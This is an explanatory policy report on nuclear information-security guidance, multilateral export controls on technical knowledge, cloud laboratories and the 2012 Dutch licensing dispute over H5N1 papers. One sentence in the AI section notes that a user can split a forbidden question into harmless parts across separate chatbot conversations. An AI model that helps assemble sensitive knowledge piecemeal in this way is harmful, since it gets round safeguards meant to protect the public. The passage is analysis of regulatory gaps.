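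The guidance is also not binding on states. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Radioactive Material and Associated Facilities* describes the series as guidance that states "can use". Two treaties, the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and the 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism, call for confidentiality, but neither contains a classification scheme.

### The revision

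The agency decided to revise the guide mainly because of computers. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), the plan for the revision, lists three concerns: computers can gather and send very large amounts of information, they increasingly take physical actions on their own, and someone who falsifies their data can make a machine or its operator do the wrong thing.

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information) from integrity (it is accurate and complete) and availability (authorised people can get it when they need it). The 2015 edition named all three but dealt mostly with confidentiality. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a paper in favour of the revision, attributes this emphasis to a tradition of guarding physical objects, including paper documents.

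The draft gives integrity and availability much more weight. One example is a calibration table, which a plant uses to convert raw sensor readings into usable values. A thief might learn little from the table, but a saboteur who changed a few numbers could cause errors in every system that depends on it. The draft therefore suggests that a state could grade each property separately, with labels such as "Secret-C, Confidential-I, Restricted-A", though it says users may find this too complicated. It also says that counting copies and guarding photocopiers no longer achieves much, and that organisations should instead have systems that detect unusual transfers, such as very large or late-night downloads.

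The biggest change on safety is that the IAEA now advises protecting accuracy and access first if wrong or missing information could do more harm than a leak. For instance, an escort that cannot open the current shipment plan may be unable to respond to an attack. An early draft went too far in this direction and listed transport plans as sensitive only because they need to be available. France pointed out that a thief would also want to read them, according to the 2024 comments in the IAEA's *Information Security for Nuclear Security (NST070)*.

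European nuclear operators, represented by the industry group ENISS, objected to the wider scope. They wanted governments to regulate confidentiality only, since operators are already responsible for the safety of their plants and so for the accuracy of technical data. Finland's regulator wanted more about safety, and Rosatom later wanted the safety material removed. The agency kept it, reasoning that an attack on a safety system is also a security matter. However, the text now refers only to "possible interfaces" with safety.

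Although the guidance is not binding, Rosatom also complained more broadly that national rules on protecting information are beyond the agency's competence, and the IAEA gave way. In the 2015 edition, the IAEA had told states to set up a single national classification system that was not specific to any industry. The draft lets a state use its existing system, adapt it or create a separate one for the nuclear sector.

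Other requests were more practical. France does not allow code words for sensitive details on open radio channels and asked the agency to delete the passage on them, but the agency only toned it down. The agency accepted a request from Pakistan's atomic energy commission to add designers and vendors to the intended readers, which covers the kind of supplier from which Khan had taken his centrifuge designs.

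The agency planned to publish the new edition in 2026. That February, the draft was still at Step 12, final editing, according to *NST070*, a page where the German nuclear safety organisation GRS tracks it. It is unclear whether the agency has published it since.

### AI systems that hold or produce sensitive information

The 2025 draft does not mention AI in its main text or in its annexes on classification and examples. Neither does the agency's revision plan, written eight months before ChatGPT came out. The IAEA's 2021 companion guide, *Computer Security for Nuclear Security*, refers readers back to the 2015 edition for what counts as sensitive.

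Some of the draft's definitions would cover AI anyway. The draft counts any equipment that stores or processes information as an "information asset". If a power station trained a model on its own security plans, it would have to protect the model as it protects a server or a safe, and limit who could ask it questions. A cloud company that ran the model would have duties under its contract. This should work reasonably well, because a nuclear regulator already oversees the power station.

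The guidance fits a public chatbot much less well. A chatbot's developer does not normally answer to a nuclear regulator, though the draft would let a state extend the rules to any company it decides holds sensitive information. A more basic problem is that the rules depend on labels, so someone has to decide how sensitive a document is and mark it. The IAEA admits that information without a label or much context, such as a remark in casual conversation, is hard to protect, and a chatbot's answer is more like such a remark than a marked document.

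Like the American classification rules, the IAEA's guidance lets officials treat individually harmless facts as sensitive when combined. It also warns that classifying information that is already public may be impractical. These two pieces of advice would conflict if a model pieced together a shipment's likely route from scattered public reports.

The advice to send all requests through one office might carry over better. A user can split a forbidden question into harmless parts and ask them in separate conversations, and a company would notice only if it looked at the conversations together.

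### Secrecy advice from an agency that spreads knowledge

The IAEA has good reason not to push secrecy too far. Under its Statute, quoted in the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the agency's main task is to speed up and expand atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. It must also foster the exchange of scientific and technical information. According to a working paper for the 2026 NPT review, held in the United Nations digital library, 146 member states have taken part in the agency's technical cooperation, including 35 of the world's least developed countries.

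The guide avoids most of this conflict by protecting information such as the route of a uranium shipment, which is very useful to a thief but of no use to a physicist abroad. The 2025 draft lists many kinds of information as not sensitive, including security regulations, general maps of sites, the accuracy of standard laboratory methods and plans to close a plant. It also warns that engineers who cannot see important design information may build a less safe plant, so secrecy can do harm even within a single organisation.

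The conflict would be much sharper for dual-use knowledge such as enrichment. The IAEA's guide is least helpful on that subject, which is probably one reason so many governments could agree on the guide.

### Effect on national practice

It is hard to tell whether the guide has changed what states do. In 2025 an Australian reviewer asked whether the IAEA had ever surveyed the labels its members use, since businesses often write "confidential" on ordinary personal data. The IAEA replied that its labels were only examples and that states had accepted them by consensus in the previous edition, but it did not cite a survey. Without one, nobody can say whether a state that classifies its transport plans does so because of the guide.

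The IAEA cannot check a country's nuclear security on its own initiative. In its 2025 report to member states, the agency says it provides help with nuclear security "upon request". Its experts review a country's physical protection when the government invites them, but their reports are usually confidential.

The disputes over the draft are some evidence that the guide matters. European operators probably argued about accuracy and availability because they expected regulators to turn the text into binding rules, and Rosatom probably pushed to narrow the advice because it expected the advice to be followed. But most of the countries that argued hardest already have nuclear regulators and secrecy laws, so the guide may change only details there.

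The guidance could do more for states that have no regulations to build on, and some of them may not attend the meetings where it is reviewed. The review committee for the series is open to all of the agency's roughly 180 member states, but one of its 2025 meetings drew 74 participants from 49 countries, according to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025). The agency scheduled a week of training in Vienna for August 2026, eleven years after the guide came out, on how to write nuclear security regulations. The IAEA's *International Training Course on Developing Regulations and Associated Administrative Measures* lists states that have no such regulations among the intended participants.

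## Export licences for technical knowledge

Export licences restrict much of the weapon-making know-how that the IAEA's guide leaves out. Four informal groups of exporting states, rather than any treaty, list the knowledge that needs a licence, and each member writes the lists into its own law. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and related technology, and the other three groups cover nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms.

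### From an agreed list to a licence

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began in 1975, when seven governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London. India's nuclear test the year before had shown that a state could misuse technology imported for peaceful purposes. The group, which now has 48 members, recounts this history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Its first list, published in 1978, covers items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Members call it the trigger list because selling anything on it triggers a demand for IAEA inspections in the buyer's country. In 1992, members added a list of dual-use goods, after one NPT party with a secret weapons programme had bought unlisted equipment and used it to build items on the trigger list.

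The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, traces it to a UN investigation of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war, which revealed that some of the ingredients and equipment had come from Western companies. Fifteen states founded the group in 1985, and 42 states and the EU now belong to it. Its five lists cover chemical ingredients, chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The Wassenaar Arrangement does similar work for conventional arms and related dual-use technology, and updates its lists every year.

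These lists become binding only when a government puts them into law. The EU merges them into Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, lists the items that need authorisation for export. The regulation applies in every member state, but national offices decide on licence applications. In the United States, the Commerce Department writes the dual-use lists into its Export Administration Regulations. Many countries outside the groups have copied the EU list.

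The groups do not vote on individual licences, but NSG members tell each other when they refuse a dual-use export and promise not to approve a similar sale without first consulting the government that refused. The Australia Group has a comparable "no undercut" policy. Without such policies, a buyer refused by one country could place the same order in another.

### What counts as technology

The NSG's guidelines, printed in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), define technology as "specific information required for" the development, production or use of a listed item. The Australia Group's definition is almost the same but uses "necessary" instead of "required". Development covers everything before production, including design research, while use covers operation, installation, maintenance and repair.

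Controlled technology may be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, which includes training, consulting and "working knowledge". On paper, the definition therefore covers tacit knowledge as well as documents. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promise to control technology as strictly as the item it relates to, but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", which allows exceptions under free-speech law.

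EU and US law define "required" technology narrowly, as only the technology "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or features that put an item on the control list. If a pump is listed because it resists corrosive chemicals, for example, the recipe for its protective coating is required technology, but instructions for bolting it to the floor are not, even though they are needed to install it.

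The NSG and the Australia Group both make two exemptions. The first is for information in the public domain, which the NSG defines as information "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so a textbook sold under copyright is still in the public domain. The exemption applies however dangerous the information is.

The other exemption is for basic scientific research, meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". The American exemption, for "fundamental research", depends more on openness than on purpose. It covers research whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. An applied engineering project at a university could therefore be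 exempt in the United States but need a licence in Germany.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also limits the know-how that members transfer in approved sales. A member selling an enrichment plant of a proven type should avoid handing over the design and manufacturing technology, and should set terms that do not let the buyer copy the plant. The buyer still gets the information it needs to install and run the plant safely. This is a sensible response to cases like A. Q. Khan's, in which the spread of centrifuge designs did more lasting damage than any single shipment of parts.

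### One e-mail

Suppose an engineer in Germany works for a company that makes a type of corrosion-resistant chemical reactor on the Australia Group's list. A former colleague, now at a company outside the EU, asks for help with a similar product. The engineer e-mails back a sales brochure, a textbook chapter on corrosion and the employer's internal instructions for lining the reactor.

The brochure is too general to count as technology, and the textbook chapter is in the public domain. The lining instructions, however, are specific information for producing a listed item, and they concern the feature that put it on the list. Neither exemption applies to them, because they are unpublished and their aim is clearly practical.

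If an engineer in Germany electronically sends controlled technical instructions to someone outside the EU, this intangible transfer counts as an export under Regulation 2021/821. Reading the instructions out over the telephone would also count. The engineer therefore needs a licence from the German export control office before sending them. Officials there would consider who the recipient is, what the recipient wants the instructions for, and whether another government has refused a similar request.

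Two engineers discussing controlled technology in a Texas office could need an export licence if one of them were a foreign national. US rules would treat the conversation as a deemed export, in effect an export to that person's home country. The UK government's *Export of technology* explains that British controls generally do not depend on nationality and apply when someone overseas gains access to the technology. The same conversation in a London office would therefore not normally need a licence, but one of the engineers might need one to open a file containing the same information on a laptop abroad.

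The engineer could also post the instructions on an open website. Once posted, they would be in the public domain, and anyone could forward them freely. It is less clear whether posting them requires a licence. American rules generally treat posting as publication, which is exempt. But Dutch officials once required a licence before a scientific manuscript could be sent to a journal. The next section describes that case.

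### Catch-all clauses

Control lists cannot name everything a weapons programme might buy. Instructions for a reactor that falls just short of the listed specification, for example, would normally need no licence. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Australia Group therefore also have catch-all clauses, which the NSG adopted in 2004. These require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned them, that it may be meant for a weapons programme.

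According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the American clauses treat an exporter as "knowing" about a forbidden use if there is a high probability of it, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no excuse. Exporters who notice "red flags", signs that a deal is abnormal, have to resolve them before going ahead. The Commerce Department can also inform a company that a particular deal needs a licence, even if it otherwise would not.

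A related American rule largely removes the public-domain exemption in weapons cases. US citizens, residents and companies may not support a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere in the world, even if they use only published research or foreign technology. CSET argues that this creates no prior restraint under the First Amendment, because the rule controls what people do, not what they publish. That argument may be weaker when the support consists of advice, because in 2010 the Supreme Court treated a ban on training terrorist groups as a restriction on speech, although it upheld the ban.

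Catch-all clauses work best when an exporter has a particular customer and can ask what the goods or information are for. They work much less well against someone who publishes to the whole world, or a business that serves thousands of strangers automatically. CSET accepts that the rules do not apply to people who neither know of a weapons use nor have received a government warning. They also generally do not apply to foreigners abroad who work with entirely foreign technology.

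### When nothing crosses a border

Customs officers could stop the ship carrying Khan's centrifuge parts to Libya because it had to call at a port. Technical knowledge can be sent by e-mail, without passing through customs, or shared in a conversation that may leave no record. The sender usually decides alone whether the information needs a licence, and officials may see it only if they later audit the company, receive a tip or investigate a weapons programme that has already used it. By then they can punish the sender but cannot retrieve the information. Nobody knows how many unlicensed transfers take place, so it is very hard to judge how well the rules work.

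Governments therefore depend heavily on people knowing the law and choosing to obey it, but many do not know it. In the preamble to Regulation 2021/821, reproduced by Lexaris, EU legislators acknowledge that universities find export control difficult, partly because researchers believe in the free exchange of ideas. The European Commission has issued guidance for research organisations on setting up internal checks. In July 2025 the NSG endorsed new advice on intangible transfers, which it lists among its *Good Practices*.

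Even people who want to comply can find it hard to tell what counts as an export. For example, a company may store a controlled file on a server abroad, where nobody opens it. Global Affairs Canada advises in *Notice to exporters no 1159* that this needs no permit if security measures make disclosure a remote possibility. Brockmann notes that other governments apply different rules to cloud storage. DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby in Brussels, complains in *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) that the EU's definition of "export" is ambiguous enough for member states to interpret it differently. The lobby has an interest in lighter rules, but it is probably right about the ambiguity.

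### Cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers operate over the internet. Emerald set up the first university cloud laboratory, at Carnegie Mellon, in 2021. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) traces how the EU would apply the Australia Group's rules to a typical cloud laboratory order.

A customer of a robotic laboratory opens an account with a name, an affiliation and payment details, then designs an experiment in the laboratory's software. Some customers send in samples. Posting a listed pathogen or chemical to a laboratory in another country is an ordinary export of goods, and officials can inspect the parcel. Other customers use the laboratory's own stock, so no goods move. The coded instructions for the robots could in theory count as controlled technology, but Brockmann and colleagues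 think this unlikely.

The results are more likely to need a licence. Many laboratories let customers watch the data in almost real time and adjust the experiment as it runs. Each batch of data that crosses a border could be a controlled transfer, and so could the final report, including any analysis by a language model. The laboratory would have to assess each case individually, which would be difficult for a start-up that may never have heard of export control.

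Brockmann and colleagues expect that most results, even an optimised DNA sequence or molecule, could come under the basic-research exemption because they are at an early stage of development. This reading seems generous, because the exemption depends on the aim of the work, and a drug company that orders an optimised molecule has a practical aim. Someone developing a weapon also has a practical aim, but would describe the work as basic research.

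The catch-all clause may not help much either, because a laboratory that sees only a customer's account and experiment may have no reason for suspicion. A state could order through a real university. But cloud laboratories could help with only part of a weapons programme. Brockmann and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone could use one to produce agents on a military scale undetected. Customers also still need laboratory experience to design an experiment well and understand why it failed.

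*US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* (Dress, 2025) reports that a biosecurity researcher urged a Commerce Department advisory committee in June 2025 to consider export controls on cloud laboratories and robotics. One argument was that controls could help the United States stay ahead in combining AI with biotechnology.

### The complaint about closed clubs

Many developing states suspect that supplier groups exist partly to protect their members' technological lead. They mainly object that a self-selected group of mostly rich countries meets in private and makes rules for everyone else's purchases. They also argue that the rules break a promise, since the treaties that ban these weapons commit their parties to share peaceful technology. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned states argued that its Article XI would rule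 out barriers to trade in chemicals. The Australia Group was again a major point of dispute when states tried to negotiate inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention.

China has since taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted Chinese resolutions on "peaceful uses" in 2021 and 2022. A third, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), followed that December. Every member of the Australia Group voted against the resolutions or abstained. Kazakhstan, then the only non-member that had formally pledged to follow the group's rules, voted for all three. China's position is awkward because it belongs to the NSG and helps to write that group's rules.

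The critics have a particularly good case on India. Supplier states formed the NSG in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and from 1992 its members required any state other than the recognised nuclear powers to put all its nuclear activities under inspection before they would sell it trigger-list items. In 2008 the group made an exception for India, which had never joined the NPT and kept its weapons. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its pause in testing. Those promises had some value, but countries that had renounced nuclear weapons could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so.

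The members reply that they restrict very little. According to the NSG, its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside IAEA inspection. Australia Group members say that their controls carry out the treaties' bans on helping others to make weapons, and they pledge not to impede trade that could not contribute to such weapons. They add that companies sell sensitive goods more readily when they trust the buyer's government to control those goods. Since 2004, Resolution 1540 has required every state, member or not, to have export controls, and anyone may use the groups' lists.

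Outsiders cannot check the claim about refusals, because the groups keep them confidential. A count would also miss long delays and scientists who never applied because they expected to be refused. Still, if the NSG's account is even roughly right, its controls have probably done little harm to ordinary nuclear science. Brockmann notes that the Chinese resolutions also drew support from states with other grievances, such as unilateral sanctions, which they treated as part of the same issue.

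The criticism that export control groups are closed to outsiders is harder to answer. The Australia Group has admitted only Mexico and India since 2007, and any member can block an applicant. States can promise to follow its rules without joining, as Albania and Montenegro did in 2025, but this gives them no vote. The members' case also gets weaker as more governments, above all the United States, use export controls to hold back economic rivals as well as to stop weapons programmes.

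### AI on the agenda

The supplier groups have discussed AI but have not announced any controls on it. The chair's statement from the Sydney meeting (Australia Group, 2025) records that members discussed emerging technology "including artificial intelligence, and noted both its benefits and risks". The statement from the Paris meeting the following June (Australia Group, 2026) repeats that sentence almost word for word. Members also discussed intangible transfers at both meetings and updated the control lists, but neither statement mentions a new entry for AI. The NSG's 2026 account of its work refers to "new and emerging technologies" without naming AI.

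The groups are slow partly because they meet once or twice a year and decide by consensus. A list entry also needs fixed technical features that a licensing officer can check, and Brockmann notes that these are hard to define while a technology is changing quickly. Many governments therefore prefer to talk to companies and rely on catch-all clauses until they know what to list.

Other states have stopped waiting and set their own controls, alone or with a few allies, as the United States has done for some AI models. Brockmann warns that this could split technical discussion among too many forums and weaken the older groups' influence over common standards. A company refused a licence in one country could then more easily find a supplier in another, which the groups were set up to prevent.

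## The H5N1 papers of 2011–2012

In the spring of 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, to get an export licence before sending a manuscript to an American journal. His team had modified the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets. According to Enemark (2017), in *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*, no European scientist had previously needed an export licence to submit a paper abroad.

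About 60 per cent of the people known to have caught H5N1 died, though the true rate was probably lower because the count included only confirmed cases. The virus hardly ever passed from one person to another, but flu researchers worried because nobody knew whether it could change in nature to spread easily among humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid two teams to investigate, Fouchier's and one under Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Both used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do, and both found that the virus could adapt. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to Science. Kawaoka sent a similar one to Nature.

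### The advisory board's first answer

Science referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, and in October the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board is a committee of outside experts that advises federal agencies on research others could misuse. It had no legal authority over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. Its only previous case, in 2005, concerned work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus. *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014) reports that the board quickly supported publication and that there was little public debate.

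This time the board unanimously recommended, in December 2011, that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The US health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors, who were free to ignore it. The department also promised to find a secure way of giving the details to scientists who needed them. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements.

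The board members explained their reasoning in Science the following month. They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and greater than the benefit of full publication. Governments needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals so that they could prepare for a pandemic, but most readers did not need to know how to make it adapt. In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. Fouchier had already announced the idea in Malta, so the board had little choice about releasing it. By raising the alarm, the board also revealed to everyone that the withheld data were valuable.

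On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The journals delayed publication and said they would print shortened papers if someone found a way to get the details to scientists with a legitimate need for them.

### The meeting in Geneva

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to meet in Geneva on 16 and 17 February to look for a practical solution. Even this small meeting required an export licence. *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), from CIDRAP News, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that the Dutch government issued one so that a few health experts could see the details under strict conditions. Participants read the full and shortened versions of both papers under tight security.

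Most of them favoured publishing the papers in full, but first wanted WHO to explain the research to the public and specialists to review the safety conditions for further work with the modified viruses. The pause on experiments would continue in the meantime. Their main reason for supporting full publication was that laboratories tracking bird flu could use the details to recognise dangerous changes in viruses from the field. They also thought the findings might help with vaccines. They concluded that publishing shortened papers was "not viable" because health laboratories needed the information urgently.

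The group agreed on every major point except full publication. According to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, the Americans Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, did not support it. The rest of the group was not entirely neutral, since it consisted largely of flu experts and public health officials, some of whom had a direct part in the research. WHO had asked the group to leave the broader social questions for another meeting.

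### The second vote

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March. Both teams had revised their papers and clarified their results. The board also heard unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

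The majority no longer thought that either paper would help anyone do harm in the near future. From the revised manuscripts, the modified viruses did not seem to them both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. Enemark notes that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died. The new field data also made the benefit to surveillance look more concrete. The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and would cooperate less. They did insist that Fouchier's paper leave out anything that would allow someone to build a highly lethal virus that spreads through the air.

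The six dissenters thought the same manuscript was dangerous. They said Fouchier's viruses appeared as harmful as the original strain, which often kills people, and that the paper gave directly usable information. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his team had worked with milder strains. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might not evolve as they had in the laboratory, and surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Focusing too much on the published mutations might even distract laboratories from more important ones.

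The board had new evidence and a clearer account of the old, so pressure alone does not explain its vote. Nobody had created the private channel that the December advice depended on, which probably also affected the vote. Both sides of the board asked the government to create one for future cases. The health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April, and Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May.

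### Why nobody could share the details privately

The plan to publish shortened papers and send the omitted details to vetted scientists failed because nobody could work out who should choose the recipients, under what law, or how to keep the details secret afterwards.

The research had been done in two countries with American money, the journals had readers everywhere, and many of the laboratories that needed the details were in countries where H5N1 was circulating. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive them. The Geneva participants could not say which organisation would control access or by what criteria. Specialists also disagreed about how many people should have access. Two of them, including the NSABB member Michael Osterholm, wanted to limit the details to a small group already working in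 WHO's flu network, while Fouchier thought that more than 100 organisations and perhaps 1,000 experts could have a claim.

No single body held the H5N1 details, so restricting them was much harder than restricting access to Mythos Preview was for Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic alone held the model and could choose its customers.

The legal basis was no clearer. In April 2012 John Holdren, the White House science adviser, wrote to a congressman that the government had no system for restricting a paper's distribution because the board had never before advised withholding part of one. Export rules could restrict some transfers of knowledge abroad, he wrote, but "serious legal and procedural hurdles" prevented officials from setting up a need-to-know system in time (summarised in CIDRAP News, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, 2012).

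Disclosure law was probably one of these hurdles. The US Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. The most obvious exemption is for classified information, but nobody had classified the H5N1 papers. If NIH had kept the full versions to share with vetted scientists, a journalist could have requested a copy, and NIH might have struggled to refuse. Classifying the papers would have solved this problem but defeated the plan, since most of the intended readers were foreigners or had no security clearance.

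Withholding the methods for security reasons could also have disqualified the teams from the American export-control exemption for fundamental research, which depends on openness. The government might then have needed a licence for each foreign recipient. Dutch officials had already treated the Geneva meeting as an export.

Even a lawful system might not have kept the details secret for long. The Geneva participants noted that the teams had used familiar methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what the shortened papers omitted. They also doubted that hundreds of people in scattered laboratories could keep the information confidential.

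Withholding the methods also posed a diplomatic risk. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had agreed on a framework under which countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of the resulting research. Many samples come from poorer countries. Enemark reports that Francis Collins, the director of NIH, warned the board in March that holding back the methods might put this agreement at risk. A country that had supplied a virus could reasonably object to American officials deciding whether its scientists could read about it.

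### The Dutch export licence

While the Americans were reconsidering, the Dutch government also claimed the authority to decide on publication. On 7 March the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required an export licence. The EU's control list under Regulation 428/2009 (since replaced by Regulation 2021/821) included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses and the technology for producing them. Two days later a Dutch newspaper reported that Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, thought he could stop publication by refusing a licence.

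Export law was an odd tool for judging a flu paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped to develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, writes in *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) that the government saw export law as the only instrument available. The code, whose advisory board had included Fouchier, only encouraged scientists to think about misuse and gave no official the power to stop a paper.

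Fouchier refused to apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here," he told Nature's news service in April. He insisted that the work was basic research and therefore exempt, and that once Science had the manuscript, the First Amendment would protect the journal from the Dutch government. The ministry replied that its lawyers had studied the exemption and found it did not cover the work. Exporting without a licence could bring up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

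On 23 April officials discussed the paper in The Hague with scientists and security experts from several countries. Fouchier then applied for the licence under protest, and Bleker granted it on 27 April. In its statement, the ministry said the minister had considered freedom of research, health and safety, and the American board's new advice, but did not explain how he had weighed them. Science published the paper in June.

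### Two judgments

Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, still wanted a ruling that he had never needed permission. After the government rejected the center's formal objection in December 2012, the center went to the District Court of North Holland in Haarlem. Its lawyer relied on the two exemptions described in the previous section, for information in the public domain and for basic scientific research.

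The court rejected both on 20 September 2013. It reasoned that the regulation exists mainly to prevent the spread of weapons, so judges should read its exemptions narrowly. In its view, the study went beyond methods that might be well known, and Science would hardly have wanted to publish it if it contained nothing new. The court also held that making H5N1 spread through the air was a practical goal, which took the work outside basic research. It added that scientists cannot decide for themselves whether their research is basic, because letting them do so would undermine the state's duties under Security Council Resolution 1540.

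The court's distinction between basic and practical research is hard to apply. Fouchier's team made the virus to learn whether it could adapt, and much basic biology involves making something to see whether it is possible. But Fouchier had weakened his position by describing the study both as basic science and as a practical help with surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Enemark thinks scientists are always tempted to do this, calling a project applied when they want public money and basic when they want to avoid export controls.

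In CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), Fouchier said that if officials applied the ruling consistently, hundreds of papers a year on listed germs would need licences across the EU. He also pointed out that the ruling would not affect his plans for H7N9, a bird flu virus that had infected 135 people in China that year and killed 43, because the list did not name it. A new virus could therefore be a pandemic threat for some time before the rule covered papers about it.

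The centre appealed, and on 18 June 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the Haarlem judgment without deciding whether the research was basic. According to Kanetake in *Balancing Innovation, Development, and Security*, the ground was that Fouchier had suffered no damage, so the lower court should not have heard the claim. He had received an unconditional licence, used it and published in the journal of his choice, and the appeal court considered that he had nothing more to gain from the case.

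### For and against restriction

The best argument for withholding the methods was that publication is permanent and the worst outcome was a pandemic. Publication could lead to accidents as well as deliberate attacks, because it would let more laboratories make the virus, and some of them would be less careful than the one in Rotterdam. Enemark cites an estimate by the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that the chance of a researcher somewhere catching such a virus by accident approaches 20 per cent over ten years. Limiting the number of readers might reduce that risk, though regulating the laboratories would address it more directly.

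Fouchier and two colleagues replied that a person with bad intentions did not need their paper, since the methods for making similar viruses were already in print. The Progressive had used the same defence in 1979, and it was weak in both cases because fitting scattered facts together takes time and skill. It was also hard to reconcile with the claim that health laboratories urgently needed the paper, since a paper that gave experts information they could not easily get elsewhere could give it to an attacker too.

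Opponents of restriction had a stronger argument when they said that a paper is not enough to make a weapon. Enemark cites Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's research on weapons programmes, which found that their use of knowledge depended heavily on organisation and management, and a document does not provide these. This finding should be more reassuring about amateurs than about a well-run state laboratory.

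Publication had real health benefits, but they were easy to overstate. Keim, the board's chairman, doubted that surveillance could spot an emerging virus in time to stop it, or that vaccines and drugs were good enough to prevent a pandemic. Still, withholding the information would have kept it from health laboratories that could use it and made it harder for other scientists to check the results. It might also have driven talented people out of the field.

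Nobody had figures that could settle the matter. One NSABB member, Michael Imperiale, argued that in such cases scientists who want to publish should have to show convincingly that the risk is insignificant. Enemark finds this too cautious because a pandemic, unlike some environmental damage, eventually ends and governments can limit its effects, though this does little for the people it kills. Enemark's other principle, that a restriction should do some good and be the least intrusive one that works, is more useful. By that test, permanently suppressing the methods looks hard to defend, since so many experts could have reconstructed them. The temporary delay that actually happened was easier to justify because it gave the researchers time to clarify their results and the board time to change its mind.

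Enemark also proposes a "permit for targeted export" as an alternative to both full publication and censorship. A government would first let the journal review the paper. If the government then judged publication too risky, the scientist would name the people outside the EU who needed the findings, and the government would license the transfer to them alone. It would also send the findings to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention, so that nobody could suspect a secret weapons programme.

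This would give European officials the legal basis that the Americans lacked in 2012. Enemark concedes that recipients could pass the findings on, and the last step would give the findings to any member government with a secret programme. The proposal might slow amateurs and reduce the number of laboratories repeating the work, but it would do little against states.

### What EU law still leaves open

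Fouchier's case showed that a European government could successfully demand an export licence for a scientific manuscript, but it did not settle whether the government was legally right to do so. The Haarlem judgment, the only one to address the question, no longer has legal force, and only the EU's Court of Justice could have issued a ruling binding on every member state. In August 2015 van der Bruggen still saw a "continuing lack of clarity" about the legal basis for licensing such papers.

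The Dutch government nevertheless believed that the courts had vindicated it, according to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, an Arms Control Law interview with van der Bruggen from the same year. He said most people assumed the old rule still applied. A scientist could challenge it in court only before applying for a licence or after being refused one. Few are likely to try, because a lawsuit can take years and a competitor may publish first.

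It is also unclear what counts as exporting a paper. The regulation covers transfers out of the EU, so sending a manuscript to a Dutch journal should not need a licence, although people around the world could read the article within minutes of publication. Van der Bruggen knew of nothing in either judgment that dealt with this. Conference talks raise the same problem. Fouchier had first announced his result in Malta, inside the EU but before an international audience.

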